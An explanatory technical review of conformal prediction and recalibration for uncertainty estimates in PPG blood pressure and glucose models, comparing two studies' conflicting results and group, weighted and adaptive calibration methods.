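Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee that doesn't require Gaussian errors or a good model. If the calibration and test recordings are *exchangeable*, then

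1 − α ≤ probability that the interval contains y ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also assumes that tied scores are negligible. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines recordings as *exchangeable* if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. When a new score is ranked with the nine old ones, it is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions, so it has an 80% chance of being in one of the first eight. A 95% interval would need the tenth smallest of nine scores, so the only guaranteed interval is infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration recordings.

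Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds even if σ is unrelated to the errors, so correct coverage is not evidence that predicted variance tracks error. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) uses the version based on absolute errors, which gives everyone a prediction interval of the same width for a given model and outcome.

Coverage is also an average over patients. In the earlier blood pressure estimate, errors had a standard deviation of 15.4 mmHg. This combined lasting offsets that differed between patients, with a standard deviation of 11 mmHg, and variation between readings from the same patient, with a standard deviation of 10.8 mmHg. An interval of 30 mmHg either side of the prediction contains 95% of all readings, but it contains 99.5% for a patient with no offset and 77% for a patient with an offset of 22 mmHg.

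Repeated recordings weaken the coverage guarantee. A new patient's recordings resemble each other more than they resemble other people's, so they aren't exchangeable with a pool of recordings from other patients. One remedy is to draw a single recording at random from each calibration patient. If the patients are exchangeable, the guarantee then holds for one recording from a new patient, but n is the number of patients rather than the number of recordings. With 45 patients, a 95% interval has a guaranteed coverage between 95% and 97.2%.

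### Better on seen patients, worse on unseen ones

Bench and colleagues applied scaling and isotonic regression to ensembles and quantile networks, and conformal prediction to single networks. For seen subjects, the calibration set had 40,673 recordings from the same 1,293 patients who appear in training and testing. For unseen subjects, it had 16,200 recordings from 45 patients who appear nowhere else. The table gives the systolic ENCE.

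| Network | Correction | Seen: before | Seen: after | Unseen: before | Unseen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, ensemble | Scaling | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.107 |
| Larger, ensemble | Isotonic | 0.103 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.106 |
| Smaller, ensemble | Scaling | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| Smaller, ensemble | Isotonic | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.104 |
| Larger, 68% quantiles | Scaling | 0.139 | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.112 |
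| Larger, single | Conformal, 68% | 0.133 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.231 |
| Larger, single | Conformal, 95% | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.084 |
| Smaller, single | Conformal, 68% | 0.102 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.115 |
| Smaller, single | Conformal, 95% | 0.102 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.067 |

On seen patients, recalibration usually helped, except where the ensemble was already good. On unseen patients, it made nearly every version worse. (The isotonic method here probably adjusts cumulative probabilities instead of variances, because it also moved the smaller ensemble's diastolic MAE on unseen patients from 7.92 to 7.97 mmHg. Changing only the variance can't do that.)

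Bench and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test patients were not similar enough. They also say they may have implemented the corrections incorrectly, and they draw no firm conclusion about which method is best for unseen patients.

For the larger ensemble, scaling reduced the share of readings within one predicted spread from 68.3% to 63.5%, and the share within two from 95.9% to 93.8%. If the errors are Gaussian, both drops mean that scaling shrank the spreads by about 9%. The network's errors must therefore have been smaller, relative to its predicted spreads, on the 45 calibration patients than on the 144 test patients.

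Chance could easily produce a 9% mismatch. If about half of the squared error comes from a Gaussian offset shared by all of a patient's readings, the mean of z² for one patient varies with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The scaling factor estimated from 45 patients then has a standard error of about 5%, and the test patients contribute a further standard error of 3%. The mismatch is about one and a half times the combined standard error. If the 16,200 recordings were independent, the standard error from the calibration set would be only 0.6%, and chance would not explain the mismatch.

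Several networks failed together, but this adds little to the evidence because they all used the same 45 people. The conformal results are also consistent with this evidence. For the larger single network, the 68% interval shrank until it held only 58.9% of readings, while the 95% interval widened slightly and held 95.3%. The calibration patients therefore had an excess of small errors but no shortage of large ones. This pattern would appear if the network was accurate for most of them and badly wrong for a few.

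More recordings from the same 45 people would barely reduce the standard error of the scaling factor T. On the same assumptions, about 200 patients would reduce it to 2.5%, and 1,000 would reduce it to about 1%. Before applying a correction, a researcher can resample whole patients and recalculate T each time. If the range of resulting values includes 1, there is little reason to change the predicted spreads.

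### Gains on outside data

Moulaeifard and colleagues also derived corrections from 16,200 calibration recordings from 45 VitalDB patients and applied them unchanged to the four outside datasets. The table gives systolic Winkler scores for the wider interval (lower is better).

| Test data | GNLL ensemble | Conformal | Scaling | Isotonic | Squared-error ensemble | Conformal | Scaling | Isotonic |
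|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New VitalDB patients | 89 | 76 | 77 | 78 | 329 | 96 | 96 | 80 |
| BCG | 92 | 78 | 79 | 81 | 279 | 123 | 122 | 90 |
| Sensors | 165 | 128 | 134 | 135 | 412 | 143 | 143 | 130 |
| UCI | 173 | 136 | 142 | 148 | 444 | 156 | 156 | 145 |
| PPGBP | 131 | 110 | 113 | 128 | 126 | 576 | 574 | 168 |

Moulaeifard and colleagues describe the gains from recalibration for GNLL models on familiar data as slight, but they were larger for single networks without dropout. Conformal prediction lowered these networks' score for the wider interval from 98 to 79. It also made the results depend much less on the random start, reducing the interquartile range between starts from 78 to 2.6. The gains were slight for the narrower interval, where the ensemble's score fell from 49.1 to between 47.7 and 48.2, and for networks with 40% dropout, whose score for the wider interval fell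 from 79 to 76 with conformal prediction.

Recalibration helped squared-error models far more than GNLL models because squared-error models have no variance output and their spreads started several times too small. With 40% dropout, isotonic regression cut the score from 403 to 80, close to the GNLL result. The comparison doesn't include a constant-width interval, so it doesn't show how much of the final score depends on the spreads tracking the errors.

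The corrections carried over to outside data partly because the networks were also overconfident on new VitalDB patients. A correction learned in one hospital can't remove overconfidence that appears only in another. On the new VitalDB patients, the GNLL ensemble needed spreads 1.33 times larger. Applying that factor to the outside datasets would give spreads of 16.8 mmHg on BCG, where 16.0 was needed, and 22.5 mmHg on PPGBP, where 21.1 was needed. On Sensors and UCI, the spreads would still be about 15% too small.

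The squared-error ensemble failed on PPGBP for the reason shown in the σ = 25 column. Its spread on PPGBP had already risen from 3.0 to 25.2 mmHg before scaling. After scaling, the wider interval's score was exactly twice the narrower one's, which happens when every reading falls inside both intervals and the scores consist only of interval width. The average spread must have been about 144 mmHg, so the wider interval extended 287 mmHg either side of the estimate. Scaling had multiplied the spreads by nearly six, which suited the tiny spreads in the calibration set but made the intervals on PPGBP far too wide.

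Isotonic regression held the score to 168, probably because its highest fitted value capped its output. But this cap can also suppress a justified increase. For diastolic pressure, isotonic regression worsened the GNLL ensemble's score on PPGBP from 61 to 89, while scaling and conformal prediction left it almost unchanged.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from how large the spreads were before scaling. Bench and colleagues began with an ensemble whose systolic spreads were already about right for new patients. Moulaeifard and colleagues began with spreads only 0.75 times the right size, perhaps because they chose their weights by MAE. Scaling fits the spreads to the errors of the calibration patients, whatever size the spreads were before. If those 45 patients made the scaled spreads 9% too small in both studies, scaling would have worsened the first ensemble,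 from 1.00 to 0.91 of the right size, and improved the second, from 0.75 to 0.91.

The measures also differ in sensitivity. For a calibrated Gaussian model, shrinking all spreads by 9% raises the ENCE from 0 to 0.10, but raises the Winkler score by only 0.4% for the 68% interval and just under 2% for the 95% interval. Widening the spreads from 0.75 to 0.91 of the right size should lower the two scores by about 3% and 13%, which matches the reported drops. A perfect correction would have lowered them by about 3% and 14%. The remaining error, which is obvious from the ENCE, could therefore go unnoticed in these Winkler scores. It would also go unnoticed in the CRPS, since that rose only from 8.71 to 8.72 mmHg when scaling worsened the ensemble of Bench and colleagues.

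The conformal methods also differ. Moulaeifard and colleagues divide errors by σ, while Bench and colleagues convert the GNLL output to quantiles and add a fixed distance, to compare it directly with quantile networks. That choice matters less for the conflict than the starting size, because ordinary scaling also made Bench and colleagues' ensembles worse.

### Corrections for groups and individual patients

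More targeted corrections need more information about the new patient.

| Correction | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Pooled scaling or conformal prediction | The signal only |
| Group-conditional | The patient's group, such as age band or diagnosis |
| Weighted for a new population | Signals or other inputs from that population, without reference values |
| Patient-level | Several reference readings from the patient |
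| Adaptive over time | A reference value after each prediction, or at least regularly |

Group-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian when the groups don't overlap, calculates q separately for each group. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a classification study, pooled calibration reached its 90% target overall but covered more than 99% of people aged 18 to 39 and only 82% of those over 60. Separate calibration brought every group to 90%, but the share of cases in the oldest group that the system referred to a clinician rose from 59% to 71%. In the youngest group, 9.5% of prediction sets were empty, meaning they contained no plausible answer.

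Small groups can undo the benefit of separate calibration. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested predictions for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease and found that separate calibration left 71% of high-risk subgroups with too little coverage, compared with 44% for pooled calibration. In one rare subgroup, the interval shrank to a fifth of the pooled width and missed the patients it was meant to cover. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) found similar instability in small subgroups, but not large ones, when predicting LDL cholesterol.

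Grouping by predicted uncertainty also leaves fewer cases to calibrate each group, as *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes in its work on changes to Parkinson's medication. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a general rate for the coverage error, which scales roughly with √(number of groups/n). Doubling the number of groups therefore requires about twice the data to keep the same error. In the blood pressure studies, one recording per patient would give 45 independent scores, enough for at most two groups at the 95% level.

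A group label may also be sensitive or missing. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, and add that the hardest group tends to widen everyone's prediction sets. They report smaller coverage gaps with a method that assigns groups at random. Age can be used without fixed groups. *Conformal and kNN Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Algorithms in Metric Spaces* (2025) uses the 20 people closest in age to set the size of a prediction region for a person's whole distribution of glucose values, and the regions widen in older people.

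Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new population. To set these weights, a clinic could supply PPG recordings without cuff readings. The weights correct for a different mix of signals, but not for a change in the blood pressure that goes with a given pulse shape.

Some studies use each person as the unit of calibration. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) puts bands around predicted trajectories of brain volume. Conformal calibration raised coverage to the 90% target for three models that had fallen short, and narrowed the bands of two others that had been too wide. The calibration still relies on other people's errors, so the guarantee may not hold for a patient from a different cohort.

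Calibrating a spread on the patient's own errors takes many readings. Ten independent errors determine a standard deviation only to within about 22%, and a conformal 95% interval needs at least 19. The first few cuff readings are more useful for correcting the patient's offset. *Change Point--Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026) corrects the estimate in this way, not the variance. Systolic errors remained larger while pressure was unstable than over the whole recording under every rule it used to time the reference readings. The rule with the lowest diastolic error in those unstable periods, 3.88 mmHg, needed nearly twice as many readings. A personal correction can evidently go out of date within one recording.

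Adaptive conformal inference, a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès that *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag for Shift-Robust Intraoperative EEG* (2026) cites in work on monitoring during surgery, updates the interval after each result:

α(next) = α(now) + γ · (intended miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers α from 0.100 to 0.082, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises it to 0.102. Over a long period, coverage approaches 90% even if the data change. But the intervals could still be too wide overnight and too narrow after every meal.

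This suits glucose forecasting, because the forecast can be checked half an hour later against the sensor's reading, though not against a blood measurement. A watch that estimates blood pressure has no reference reading unless its owner uses a cuff.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) combines a GNLL-trained glucose forecaster with a conformal check that reduces or rejects risky insulin doses. In simulated adults, glucose was below 70 mg/dL 8.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% under a conventional controller. The two controllers also choose doses differently, so the result doesn't show how much calibration helped, and the paper doesn't report how often the conformal limits held. The simulated patients also ate the same four meals at the same times each day, which makes past errors a much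 better guide to future errors than they would be for most people.
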